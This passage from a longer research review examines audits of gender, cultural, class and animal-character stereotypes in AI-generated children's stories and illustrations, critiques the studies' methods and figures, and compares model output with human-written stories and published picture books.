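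The 2024 audit adds little here. Rooein and colleagues found no distinct patterns in the words associated with mothers and fathers. In several of their tables, the rows for fathers, mothers and parents are also identical to the rows for Hindu, Muslim and Christian families, so something probably went wrong when they sorted the stories. The rows for daughters and sons don't have this problem.

#### What the counts leave out

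The main weakness of the larger audit is that its counts only partly match human readers' impressions. Three readers compared 50 pairs of stories, and their ratings followed the counts for communion but barely for agency. The correlations for ability and family were even lower, at 0.04 and 0.12, and either could be due to chance. The readers mostly agreed with one another, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation.

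For the balance between agency and communion, the counts matched the reviewers' comparisons of paired stories somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.49. This makes the 16.3% figure more meaningful than the 8.5% one. But Muthukumarana and colleagues report only how well the ratings matched the counts, not whether the reviewers found the sons' stories more assertive overall, which would have been the most direct test of the stereotype.

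GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, also judged the same 50 pairs. Its agreement with the human reviewers was between 0.18 and 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor therefore can't yet solve the problem by having that model read the stories instead.

The audit's largest percentage difference, 112% for career words, is also its least reliable, because three of the models never used a career word and the others rarely did. The difference doesn't show that models steer daughters away from work.

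A story written for a daughter may also have a boy or a fox as its hero. The researchers varied the recipient and counted words about every character, but did not record who the protagonist was. University of Washington researchers found that animal characters in generated stories are rarely female. If a model writes a daughter a story about a kind rabbit called "he", the audit's word counts include the rabbit's kindness but do not show that the story has no heroine.

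The audit's prompt used the phrase "my male child", which few parents would write and which may not affect a model in the same way as "my son". All the stories were short and in English. The audit also had no condition that left the child's gender open, so it can't show whether the models change their stories for daughters, for sons, or for both. Rooein and colleagues did include such a condition, and when the prompt said "my child", GPT-4o often wrote about a squirrel or an owl.

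### Why one gap is 55% and the others are under 20%

The two audits measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 55% figure refers to descriptions of the protagonist's looks, while the gaps of 7% to 19% refer to character words in the whole story. Muthukumarana and colleagues had no word list for appearance, so their results can't confirm or refute the 55% figure.

Much of the contrast between these percentages comes from how common each kind of word is. If a story for a son has two words about the hero's looks and a story for a daughter has three, the one extra word is an increase of 50%. Sociability words are much more common, so a difference of nearly one word per story comes to only 14%. Percentages tend to be largest for things that stories seldom mention, which is also why the career figure is so high.

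The method of counting matters too. Rooein and colleagues counted only words about the protagonist. The larger audit also included words about grandmothers, villagers and wolves, who may be much the same whoever the story is for, and this would dilute any difference in the main character. The stories in the 2024 audit could also be several times longer, which leaves more room to describe a character's appearance.

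The age of the models is a poor explanation, because GPT-4o was in both audits and one of the newest models had the largest gap in agency and communion. A more relevant factor is that Rooein and colleagues put one striking percentage in their abstract, although most of the correlations in their tables are weak. In the full text of the stories from all three models, no word had a correlation above 0.15 with the child's gender. A reader who saw only those tables would expect modest differences, much like those in the later audit.

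Models appear to describe heroines' looks noticeably more often than heroes', though nobody has measured the difference well, and to change the rest of the vocabulary slightly. It would be wrong to conclude that stories for daughters are 55% more stereotyped than stories for sons.

### What reading the plots adds

A story's plot can be stereotyped even if its wording isn't. In *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) examined 15 stories in detail, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their prompt asked for about 500 words and five characters: a main character, a villain, a helper, a "desired character" and a dispatcher, who sends the hero on the quest. They adapted these roles from the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who identified recurring character types in fairy tales. The prompt didn't mention anyone's gender.

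Eleven of the 15 main characters were female, including all of Gemini's and Claude's. These heroines climb ridges, cross dangerous ground and face their enemies. But in one of Gemini's stories, the heroine flees the villain and the man she desires saves her. In another, a mysterious messenger stops the final confrontation. A third heroine, an aspiring artist, draws her courage from a successful male artist. The only Gemini heroine who tries to rescue a man is a ship's captain. She fails, and everyone dies. Claude's heroines protect libraries and lighthouses with the help of learned women, but when the conflict becomes physical, a man usually intervenes.

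Counting words that express agency would not show that a man rescues the heroine. These stories would score high because she does brave things for most of the story, while the rescue might take only two sentences. The rescue could even raise the score, since the man's brave deeds add more agency words. Counting female protagonists would not show the rescue either.

Four of ChatGPT's five stories are about men, and in two of those the hero rescues a woman. One of the women later tells her rescuer, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage." Her line complicates the stereotype in a way that a count would also miss.

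All 15 villains were male. Raffini and colleagues argue that the models now write heroines like those of recent Disney films but still cast men as the rescuers or villains of old fairy tales. The male characters who fit neither role were mostly very old or very young. The heroines were still often graceful, pale or slim, which fits the 2024 audit's finding about appearance.

Fifteen stories are far too few to estimate how often any of this happens. The stories weren't written for children, and the prompt encouraged a fairy-tale plot by requiring a villain and somebody to desire. The readers also knew what they were looking for. The study is best read as showing that a story can pass a count and still have an old-fashioned plot. Nobody appears to have read a large set of matched stories for daughters and sons in this way.

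McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot for *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, a study of stories about adults. The men in the stories got plans, ambitions and futures, while the women got emotions, relationships and people to care for. Children's stories could differ in the same way, and word counts might miss it because the difference is in the plot. A bedtime story could call a girl clever and brave on every page and still end with her going home to look after her grandmother, while the boy's story ends with him building a ship.

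In *Narrativas no sexistas para la infancia e inteligencia artificial*, Azevedo, Ferreira-Boo and Neira Rodríguez (2024) analysed one children's story from each of two storybook apps and four chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and judged all six to be free of gender stereotypes. In the stories, a girl dreams of being a pirate captain, a boy loves cooking, and two friends play football and play with dolls.

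However, five of the six prompts had asked for a boy and a girl who break stereotypes. The study shows that even the models of 2024 could write such stories when asked, but a parent who types "a story for my daughter" hasn't asked for that.

The sixth story is more informative. On the app Storyville Tales, Azevedo and colleagues asked only for a fairy tale with a prince and a princess, for ages six to eight. The app offered three stories. In the blurbs, the prince was always brave, while the princess was daring in one, wise in another and had no adjective in the third. The researchers picked the story with the daring princess because it seemed to depart most from the classic tales. Its prince and princess are twins who share the same virtues. This is a good result, but it comes from the most promising of the three stories.

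### Models released since mid-2026

No published audit appears to compare stories for daughters and sons from models released since mid-2026. Muthukumarana and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge stories but not to write them. Parents who use a leading chatbot today are therefore probably getting stories from models that nobody has publicly tested for such differences.

The closest recent evidence is about advice rather than stories. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report from October, describes an investigation of ChatGPT by the children's rights organisation Plan International. ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who said they were girls, while it suggested that boys become doctors or firefighters. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than it did girls. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders, but never boys.

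The news report omits which version of ChatGPT the investigators used, and giving advice is a different task from storytelling, so these findings can't replace a test of bedtime stories. A new audit would be fairly easy to run because the prompts and word lists already exist. It would be more useful if it also included plain prompts with no country or religion, recorded who the protagonist is, and had people read enough of the stories to see who rescues whom.

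## Culture, religion and class in generated stories and pictures

Cues about a family's background change a generated story far more than the child's gender does. In the stories that Rooein and colleagues collected, the word "desert" had a correlation of 0.87 with Middle-Eastern families, while no word had a correlation above 0.15 with the child's gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues compared only daughters with sons, so their audit provides little evidence about how the stories differ between cultures.

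### Where the stories take place

Rooein and colleagues recorded the setting of each story, choosing one option from a short list. As with the heroes' attributes, GPT-4o did most of the labelling. They had 135 stories for each of six ethnic labels:

| Family in the prompt | Desert | Forest or other green place | Magical place | Mountains | In a village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1% | 67% | 26% | 1% | 53% |
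| Asian | 0% | 50% | 21% | 28% | 80% |
| European-American | 0% | 50% | 41% | 7% | 65% |
| Latino | 1% | 44% | 13% | 37% | 87% |
| Middle-Eastern | 76% | 1% | 9% | 3% | 49% |
| White | 0% | 22% | 74% | 2% | 19% |

The most concentrated settings are deserts, in 76.3% of stories for Middle-Eastern families, and magical places, in 74.07% of stories for white families. "White" and "European-American" describe largely the same people, yet using the second label nearly halves the share of magical settings and more than triples the share of villages. Some of this difference may come from how settings were categorized, since an enchanted forest is both green and magical but could be counted only once. Even so, the models clearly respond to the label itself as well as to the people it describes.

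Vague labels also seem to produce more clichés. Desert stories were less common when the parent named a country than when the parent used the label "Middle-Eastern". Their share was 61% for Egypt, 41% for Iraq and 16% for Iran. But precise labels can be just as limiting. Of the 135 stories for Tajik families, 134 took place in the mountains. Rooein and colleagues point out that Tajikistan is mountainous, but Tajik children also live in towns.

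Villages were the usual setting for nearly every group of families, with about 61% of all stories set in a village and only about 6% in a city. None of the 135 stories for Japanese families took place in a city, and only one each did for Chinese and German families. Stories for German families were set in villages more often (78%) than those for Kenyan families (58%), so the pattern looks more like a fairy-tale convention than a stereotype that poor countries are rural. Even so, a child in Tokyo or Lagos will rarely hear a story set in a city like their own.

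### Heritage as a character trait

The abstract of *Biased Tales* says that stories about non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children. However, the detailed results suggest that the models emphasise heritage most for minorities within Western countries. Among the protagonists' attributes, "heritage" had a correlation of 0.38 with African-American families and 0.48 with Jewish families, and "tradition" had a correlation of 0.42 with Jewish families. Many of these families are Western. When the prompt gave a nationality instead, no attribute had a correlation above 0.10 with any region.

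Some of the cultural heritage that models add to these stories is wrong. The name most typical of stories for African-American families was Kofi, which is common in Ghana but rare in the United States. In Llama 3's stories, the word "Africa" had a correlation of 0.77 with African-American families. GPT-4o's heroes for these families were distinctively "strong" (0.54) and "resilient" (0.36), while its heroes for white families were "sparkling" and "helpful". "Strong" and "resilient" are compliments, but they suit a child facing hardship, which the prompts hadn't mentioned.

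Rooein and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish stories for developed countries from stories for developing ones. It was correct 89% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. The 54% seems too low, because only about six of the 28 countries are developed, so always answering "developing" should have been correct about 79% of the time. The figure would make sense if the 1,755 stories whose prompts named no country were counted in the developed group. The percentages for Britain, Italy and the United States suggest the same mistake, because they fit totals of 720 stories per country instead of 135.

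If so, the classifier was partly separating stories that named a developing country from stories that named no country, such as those for an Asian or Muslim family. Stories for developing countries are probably still easy to recognise, but the 89% doesn't reflect only the difference between rich and poor countries. The mistake could also explain why the stories for Italians were the most varied in the collection.

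### One story with the names changed

Localization means adapting a text for people in a particular place. Templated localization puts local names, foods and places into one generic plot. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, the setting and the values.

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a story about honesty. In the templated version, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice, while Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket practice. Each gets too much change and goes back to return it. In the holistic version, Mark returns an extra five-dollar bill at a bagel shop in Pittsburgh. Biren, a tired driver in Mumbai, is almost home after his last ride when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back to return it.

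To find out which kind models produce, Bhatt and colleagues asked five of them for children's stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. With five stories per prompt, this gave about 600,000 stories. They then analysed each model's stories in four steps:

1. **Score the words.** For each nationality, they gave every word a score for how closely it goes with that nationality's stories. The score is ln[*p*(word and nationality) / (*p*(word) × *p*(nationality))], divided by −ln *p*(word and nationality), where *p* is a share of the collection. Suppose 10 stories out of 1,000 are for Indian children, and "samosa" appears in 10 stories, 5 of them Indian. Chance would predict 0.1 such stories, so the word is 50 times as common as expected. The score is ln 50 / −ln 0.005, or 0.74, where 1 is the maximum.
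2. **Mask them.** They replaced the highest-scoring words with blanks, starting with the top 1% of the vocabulary and gradually masking more.
3. **Test a classifier.** A program that had learned from the unmasked stories tried to name the nationality of each masked one. They looked for the point at which it did no better than guessing.
4. **Compare what remains.** They measured how many four-word sequences the masked stories had in common. "A cat sat on the table" and "A dog sat on the floor" become identical once the animals and the furniture are blank.

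The classifier scored 0.968 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini's unmasked stories, where guessing would score 0.005. Masking 11% of the vocabulary reduced its score to the level of guessing. Across the five models, the share of vocabulary that had to be masked ranged from 9% to 17%. These percentages count each distinct word in the collection once, so they don't show how much of a page is cultural detail.

The masked stories for different nationalities overlapped 26% to 67% more than the originals, depending on the model, whereas masking the same number of random words reduced the overlap by 41% to 57%. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a suitable name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and a hero "became a role model" in stories for 192. Many stories also had a school with a local-sounding name. For South Korea, the school was called "Hanbok", which is a traditional form of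 dress.

This is good evidence that the obvious national differences come from a fairly small set of words, but weaker evidence that the stories are otherwise the same. Even after masking, two GPT-4o mini stories for different nationalities shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences. The classifier had also learned from unmasked stories, where it could use names and foods to identify the nationality. A classifier trained on masked stories might have picked up subtler differences. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that some signs of nationality remained after masking.

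#### Offensive markers

Bhatt and colleagues also checked the masked words, or cultural markers, against a list of national stereotypes that people in each region had rated for offensiveness. They report that the markers for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, were offensive on average. But the average covers only markers that appear on the list. For GPT-4o mini, under 2% of any country's markers did, and for most countries none did.

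The word matches included "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia, compared with "witty" and "sophisticated" for China. Word matching ignores context, so "violent" could describe a storm, and the beggar could be someone the hero helps. One of the 125 topics was corruption, which naturally involves some unpleasant characters. The pattern deserves a closer look because the negative words mostly matched poorer countries, but someone would have to read the stories to know whether they are insulting.

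### The same plot in 236 countries

Counting four-word sequences can't show whether two stories have the same plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, combined word counts with reading. They asked GPT-4o mini to write 50 stories of 1,500 words for each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

In a recurring plot, someone lives in a small town or returns to it from the city, finds that the community is losing its traditions or faces a developer or a drought, and saves it by organising an event such as a festival. In the American stories, the town often has an abandoned railway station, and 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, a girl first meets a spirit in the forest, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". A heroine in Ghana revives her village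 by teaching everyone traditional dances. A few Indian heroes leave home to get an education, but many of them come back.

In the generated Norwegian stories, this plot can replace that of Norway's best-known folktales, in which Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves his family, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going home. Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Norway, add that the generated details fit an outsider's idea of the country. Freya is a rare name there, and towering pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords.

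The claim covers all 236 countries, but Rettberg closely read the stories for only four nationalities and sampled many of the others. The stories weren't for children, and they all came from one small, old model. Rettberg and Wigers raise the possibility that their prompt caused the similarity, and asking for "a Norwegian story" may invite a tale about Norwegian traditions. Still, Bhatt and colleagues used a different method and found signs of a shared template in children's stories from the same model.

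### Class, religion and other languages

Parents rarely mention their social class in a prompt, and in about 78% of Rooein and colleagues' stories, the labellers found no sign of whether the characters were rich or poor. The remaining stories tended to match familiar stereotypes. Poverty was most common in stories for Filipino families, at 13%, and absent from stories for white families. Wealthy settings appeared in 19% of stories for white families and 19% of stories for Middle-Eastern families. Rooein and colleagues attribute the wealth in Iranian and Egyptian stories to princes and other royal characters.

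In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stated the family's class in their prompts. In a typical prompt, an Egyptian mother from a working-class Muslim family asks for a bedtime story for her six-year-old boy. They used every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two classes, three parental roles and three options for the child's gender. They ran each prompt five times in eight languages on three small open models, producing 349,920 stories. Another model then listed each story's setting, cultural references and hero's traits. People checked 800 stories and judged about 86% of that model's entries at least partly correct.

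With Qwen 3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, "market" and "diligent" were typical of stories for working-class families, while "creative" and "garden" were typical of stories for wealthy ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, stories for Muslim families had more words like "obedient" and "diligent", and stories for Christian families had more affectionate and playful words. A working-class or Muslim child may therefore hear more about hard work and obedience. However, Ouyang and colleagues chose these words by how reliably their use differed between groups. Even a tiny difference can be reliable in a collection this large, so the words show the direction of the bias better than its size.

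The gender stereotypes appeared in other languages too. Both 8B models used more words about warmth and relationships in girls' stories in every language tested. In boys' stories, Qwen used more words about intelligence, especially in Arabic and Russian, whereas Llama used more words about agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Llama's stories about girls and boys also differed more in languages with grammatical gender, but Qwen's didn't. Qwen's pattern was similar across most languages, while Llama's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several others, so an English audit of Llama would be a poor guide to the stories a Japanese family gets.

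The third model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since it repeatedly used generic phrases such as "family values".

A language-identification program recognised 99.5% of the English stories as English, but only 49% of the Swahili stories as Swahili, and just 31% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. Ouyang and colleagues' claim that the two larger models kept their quality high in all languages is inconsistent with their own figures for Swahili. The results on stereotypes in Swahili cover only the stories that passed the filter. A parent using one of these models in Swahili would often get no usable story, though the leading chatbots are much larger and may do far better.

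### Pictures

Storybook apps also generate illustrations, and a picture has to show a character's skin colour, clothes and home even if the text doesn't mention them. No published audit appears to have tested the illustrations in Gemini Storybook or any similar app.

The closest evidence comes from *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote prompts about two people without specifying who did what, such as a scene where either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. They asked for each scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, then judged whether the result followed the stereotype, reversed it or did neither. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google followed the stereotype in 25.9% of the photographs, about 36% of the storyboards and 44% of the comics.

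Park and colleagues conclude that telling a story in pictures brings out more bias. But comics also reversed the stereotype more often than photographs did, because a comic has to show who did what, while a photograph can leave it open. For English prompts, about 42% of the comics followed the stereotype and about 41% reversed it. Bias was clearer for Korean prompts, where the figures were about 46% and 34%.

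The details of the pictures are more revealing than these totals. The truck driver looked confused or incompetent when he failed to help, but the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule. A blind character who relied on others needed physical help with everyday tasks, while a female nurse who relied on others was emotionally vulnerable or depended on a man. The models also marked religion with simple symbols, such as a cross necklace or a kippah, and some pictures for Korean prompts had overly traditional East Asian scenery.

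### Disability and family structure

None of the large story audits varied whether the child or the hero had a disability, and no published audit appears to cover disability in generated children's stories. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of image generators in which people with various disabilities assessed the pictures. The pictures often showed disabled people as wheelchair users, or as sad or lonely, and sometimes made the equipment more visible than the person. Such work is still uncommon. Automated audits of image generators mostly cover gender and race, according to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

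There is even less evidence on family structure. The audits' prompts mention mothers, fathers and grandparents, but never two mothers, a single father, a stepfamily or an adopted child. Park and colleagues left out family structure and sexual orientation, along with other categories that were hard to draw or available in only one language. No published audit appears to have tested what models write for children with same-sex parents.

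*Unequal Voices* (2025) reports that language models write identifiably different text when they simulate or talk to queer people. Rettberg and Wigers mention an artist who couldn't get DALL-E, an older OpenAI image generator, to include lesbian women in his work. These reports are reasons to test whether models also write different stories for children with same-sex parents. A simple test would use two matched prompts from a mother, one mentioning "my husband" and the other "my wife". Researchers could then check whether the second story includes two mothers, and whether it turns into a lesson about tolerance while the first is an adventure.

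### When a cultural marker becomes a stereotype

A dragon in a story for a Chinese family, or a pyramid in a story for an Egyptian one, is usually a fair guess at what the parent wants, and ignoring the family's background wouldn't make the story neutral. Rooein and colleagues checked 100 stories by hand and found that 91 mentioned the family's background in their opening lines. Most of the other nine felt British or American, whatever the prompt said.

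Bhatt and colleagues accept that templates can be the right choice when the aim is to keep the content and make it more familiar. A parent who wants a lesson about honesty may be happy with the same plot and a different drink. An Indian child growing up in Chicago might recognise more of her life in the tea shop than in Biren's night in the Mumbai traffic. The holistic version may also contain a stereotype, since the American is a customer and the Indian is a driver.

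A cultural marker is easiest to criticise when it is wrong for the family, such as a Ghanaian name for a family from Atlanta, but outsiders may not notice the mistake. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries in working out how to judge cultural images. A main conclusion of the workshops was that members of a culture should judge the images of it.

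An accurate marker can still become a stereotype through repetition, as the mountains do in the stories for Tajik families. The marker's role in the story also matters. If a Jewish heroine lights the Hanukkah candles and then solves a burglary, her religion is part of her life, but the plot depends on her wits. If her main trait is "heritage" and all she wants is to honour it, she has the label from the prompt instead of a personality.

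The same reasoning applies to disability. A mother who mentions that her son uses a wheelchair probably wants a hero who uses one too, but she may prefer to have the hero track down a dragon rather than learn to accept himself.

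## Whether models amplify stereotypes or repeat them

The gaps between stories for daughters and sons, or for Tajik and white families, come from comparing a model's stories with one another, so they don't show that a human storyteller would do better. Rooein and colleagues claim that language models also amplify stereotypes, and testing that claim requires figures from outside the model.

A model amplifies a stereotype when the stereotype is stronger in its output than in a stated baseline. Suppose two-thirds of the animals in a library's picture books are male. A model amplifies this imbalance if 90% of the animals in its stories are male, repeats it if two-thirds are, and reduces it if 55% are, even though males are the majority in all three cases. If the model only repeats the imbalance, a parent worried about it cannot reduce it by switching to the library's books.

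### Choosing a baseline

The most direct baseline for a model's stories is its training text. If 60% of the foxes in that text are male and 95% of the model's foxes are, the model has amplified the imbalance. But most developers keep their training text private. Melanie Walsh, who has studied animal characters in both books and generated stories, told the University of Washington that researchers studying models "can only poke at them from the outside". Even with access to the text, a researcher would have to decide whether to count all of it or only the children's stories.

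Published children's books are a more relevant comparison for a family, because a generated story often replaces one. They are a good baseline for measures such as the number of heroines, but they can't be a baseline for the gap between daughters' and sons' stories, because a printed book has the same words for every listener, even if parents pick different books for each child.

Researchers can also give people the same prompt as the model and compare their stories with the model's. This is the fairest test of a model as a storyteller, and the ideal participants would be parents making up bedtime stories.

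Researchers can compare stories about jobs with labour statistics or with people's ratings of how male or female a job seems. The ratings measure the stereotype rather than the workforce.

Comparing a model's stories with an even split between males and females doesn't show whether the model amplifies stereotypes, because its stories can be uneven and still be more balanced than those by human writers.

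### What human authors write

Human authors have not set a high standard for avoiding stereotypes. Walsh and three colleagues read about 300 popular English-language picture books for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data journalism piece on animal characters. They took roughly 30 books from each decade since 1950, plus some older classics. They chose those with the most ratings on the review site Goodreads, so the sample reflects what families read now. For each animal that mattered to the story, they noted the pronouns, titles such as "Mr", and family roles such as "mother".

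Of the more than 800 animals in the final display, 66.1% were male, 31.3% were female and 2.6% were neither. Among species that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male. Frogs and wolves were male over 90% of the time. The broad pattern hasn't changed over the decades, although a larger share of pigs have been female since about 2000, with characters such as Olivia.

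Older books show the same imbalance. *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011), a Florida State University news release, describes a study of a century of American children's books. Only one Caldecott award winner between 1938 and 2000 had a female animal as a central character without also having a male one. That book, *Have You Seen My Duckling?*, is about a mother duck looking for her young.

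*Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh's study of generated animal stories, summarises more of this research. McCabe and colleagues, whose study the Florida release describes, found that girls and women became steadily more common in children's books during the twentieth century, but female animals did not. Casey, Novick and Lourenco (2021) looked at sixty years of books and also found a stronger bias towards males among animals than among people. Adukia and colleagues (2023) found that males were overrepresented in active storylines.

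Children's books can carry stereotypes in their wording as well as in their choice of characters. In *What Might Books Be Teaching Young Children About Gender?*, Lewis and colleagues (2021) analysed 247 popular, contemporary books for young children. They looked at which words tend to occur together and found that the more feminine groups included words about emotions, while the more masculine groups included words about tools. Many of the books also associated girls with reading and boys with maths.

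For *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023), Toro Isaza and colleagues built a program that lists, in order, the events each fairy-tale character takes part in. They found that male and female characters differed both in the kinds of events and in their order. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) reports that fairy tales consistently portray women as weak and men as powerful or brutal.

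A model that learned from all this could write gentle heroines and male bears without amplifying anything.

### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites* is the best test of amplification in anything like a children's story. Finkley, Li and Walsh gave six models an unfinished line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, never mentioning the animal's gender, and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals, four destinations (a river, a farm, a kitchen and a store), and two or three temperatures per model. They ran every combination 50 times, which gave 23,800 stories.

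A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2% (513 stories). The remaining 57.2% followed the neutral default, in which the model either calls the animal "it" or avoids pronouns by repeating "the bear".

Even 2.2% may be too high. The researchers checked 200 stories by hand and found that about a fifth of those the program had labelled female were not. If that error rate held throughout, the true figure would be about 1.7%.

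The models differed greatly:

| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | about 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |

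GPT-5.1 wrote many more male animals and fewer female ones than GPT-4o, even though it is the newer model. Mistral's model wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all cats. Across the six models, 8 of 3,400 bears were female.

#### The comparison with people

The Pudding gave nearly the same task to 1,327 people for *Bears Will Be Boys*, and Finkley, Li and Walsh used those people's answers as a baseline. Of the animals people wrote about, 39.8% were male and 13.4% were female. The researchers conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal.

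That figure isn't quite like for like. The people completed only the river version, while the 2.2% covers all four destinations. The models wrote slightly more female animals when the destination was a river:

| | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 3 |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 11 |
| Models, all four destinations | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 19 |

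On the river prompt, people were 4.8 times as likely as the models to write a female animal. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did, but their ratio of males to females was higher, at about 11 to 1 compared with 3 to 1 for people. Whether the models amplified the male bias therefore depends on the measure. The ratio is the better measure of the stereotype because it counts only the animals that were given a gender.

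Finkley, Li and Walsh argue that an overreliance on neutral wording makes the bias worse. From their figures, neutral wording appears to account for less than half of the gap between people and models in the share of animals that are female. People gave a gender to 53.2% of the animals, and the models gave one to 34.4%. If the models had kept people's ratio of three males to one female, 8.7% of their animals would have been female. The actual figure was 2.8%, which is 10.6 percentage points lower than the figure for people. About 4.7 of those points come from leaving more animals without a gender, and about 5.9 come from making the gendered animals more heavily male.

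The table of models supports the same conclusion. OLMo 3 used the most neutral wording, and its ratio of males to females was close to people's. Gemini and GPT-5.1 used the least and had about 36 males for every female.

The models' neutral wording adds to the bias because they use it unevenly. In the river stories, the models left 98.7% of birds and 88.6% of cats without a gender, while human authors left 64.2% and 52.7%. Birds and cats are the animals that human authors most often make female. The models used neutral wording less often than people did for dogs, which are usually male in books.

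#### How far to trust the human figures

The survey respondents were readers of The Pudding who answered an invitation on social media or by email, with a chance to win merchandise, so they weren't a random sample. More of them identified as women than as men. They may think about gender more than most parents do, which could have raised the number of female animals. The survey also disguised its purpose with an introduction about a study from the 1980s, and the models weren't given that introduction.

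These problems could change the size of the gap but probably wouldn't remove it. If typical parents wrote only half as many female animals as the survey's respondents, they would still write more than twice as many as the models. The result doesn't depend on one unusual model either, since even Claude, which had the highest share of female animals, reached only 3.8% across all destinations.

The shortness of the stories is a bigger limitation. A writer can easily avoid pronouns for three sentences, and 26% of the people did so by repeating the animal's name. Avoiding them in a 500-word bedtime story is awkward, and only about 2% of the animals in the picture books were called "it". A model that has to use "he" or "she" might use "she" more often than these results suggest, or it might make most of its neutral animals male. No published study appears to have compared full-length animal stories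 by models and people.

The models compare even less well with published books than with people's stories. About 32% of the gendered animals in The Pudding's books were female, compared with 25% in people's stories and 5% in the models' stories across all four destinations. The comparison with books is rougher, because the books are longer and include many other species, but it suggests that authors and editors make a larger share of their animals female than people do when they improvise.

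### Stories about people at work

Stories about jobs have the opposite imbalance. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), Spillner asked GPT-3.5 for 27 stories about a day in the life of a person in each of 66 jobs, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. 66% of the main characters were women.

Spillner's baseline was a set of ratings from 2003, in which people scored jobs from 1 (very likely a woman) to 7 (very likely a man). The study treats a score of 4 as an expectation of 50% men, a score of 7 as 100%, and so on. Compared with this baseline, the stories exaggerated some stereotypes and reversed others:

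- **More female than the ratings:** every stereotypically female job, including nurses, hairdressers and secretaries. All but five of these jobs had no male characters at all.
- **More male than the ratings:** many manual and lower-status jobs, such as carpenter, butcher and bartender, and a few others, such as computer programmer.
- **Reversed:** astronauts, lawyers, dentists and research scientists, at least 80% of whom were women. For doctors, the figure was 97%.
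- **Roughly even:** pilots, chefs, bankers and professors.

These stories would show a child that women can be astronauts, but they include no male nurses. Spillner also asked for "children's stories" and saw a similar pattern, but didn't analyse those stories in detail.

A weakness in the claim that GPT-3.5 exaggerated the stereotype of the female hairdresser is that it relies on ratings of how likely people think something is, which may not match what they would write. Suppose thirty people each give hairdressers a score of 2, which Spillner's formula turns into an expectation of 83% women. Each person invents only one hairdresser, and all thirty might choose a woman because that seems likelier. Then 100% of their hairdressers would be women, just as in the model's stories. To find out whether the model exaggerates, researchers would have to ask people to write the stories.

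Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, compared models' stories with both ratings and American labour statistics. They asked six small models for the opening of a story about a character with a given job, 75 times for each of 100 jobs, and inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 of the jobs, and at least 80% were men in only five. The median job is 47% male in the labour statistics and 57% male in the ratings, but it was under 20% male in every model's stories.

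Even so, the old stereotype persists in the order of the jobs. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most to least male and compared the models' rankings with the ratings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The values ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. At 0.7, two rankings agree on about 85% of pairs.

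The models had therefore raised women's share of nearly every job while largely keeping the stereotyped order of jobs from most to least female. If a model made all nurses, 85% of lawyers and 30% of mechanics women, each share would be higher than in the real workforce, but a child could still learn from its stories that nursing is for women and repairing engines is for men.

Chen and colleagues add that the models matched people's beliefs more closely than they matched labour statistics, for which the values were lower, at 0.55 to 0.66. All six models showed this difference, but it was small. The comparison is also less precise because the official statistics combine some separate jobs, such as writers and authors, into one category.

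### Children's stories with no job or animal in the prompt

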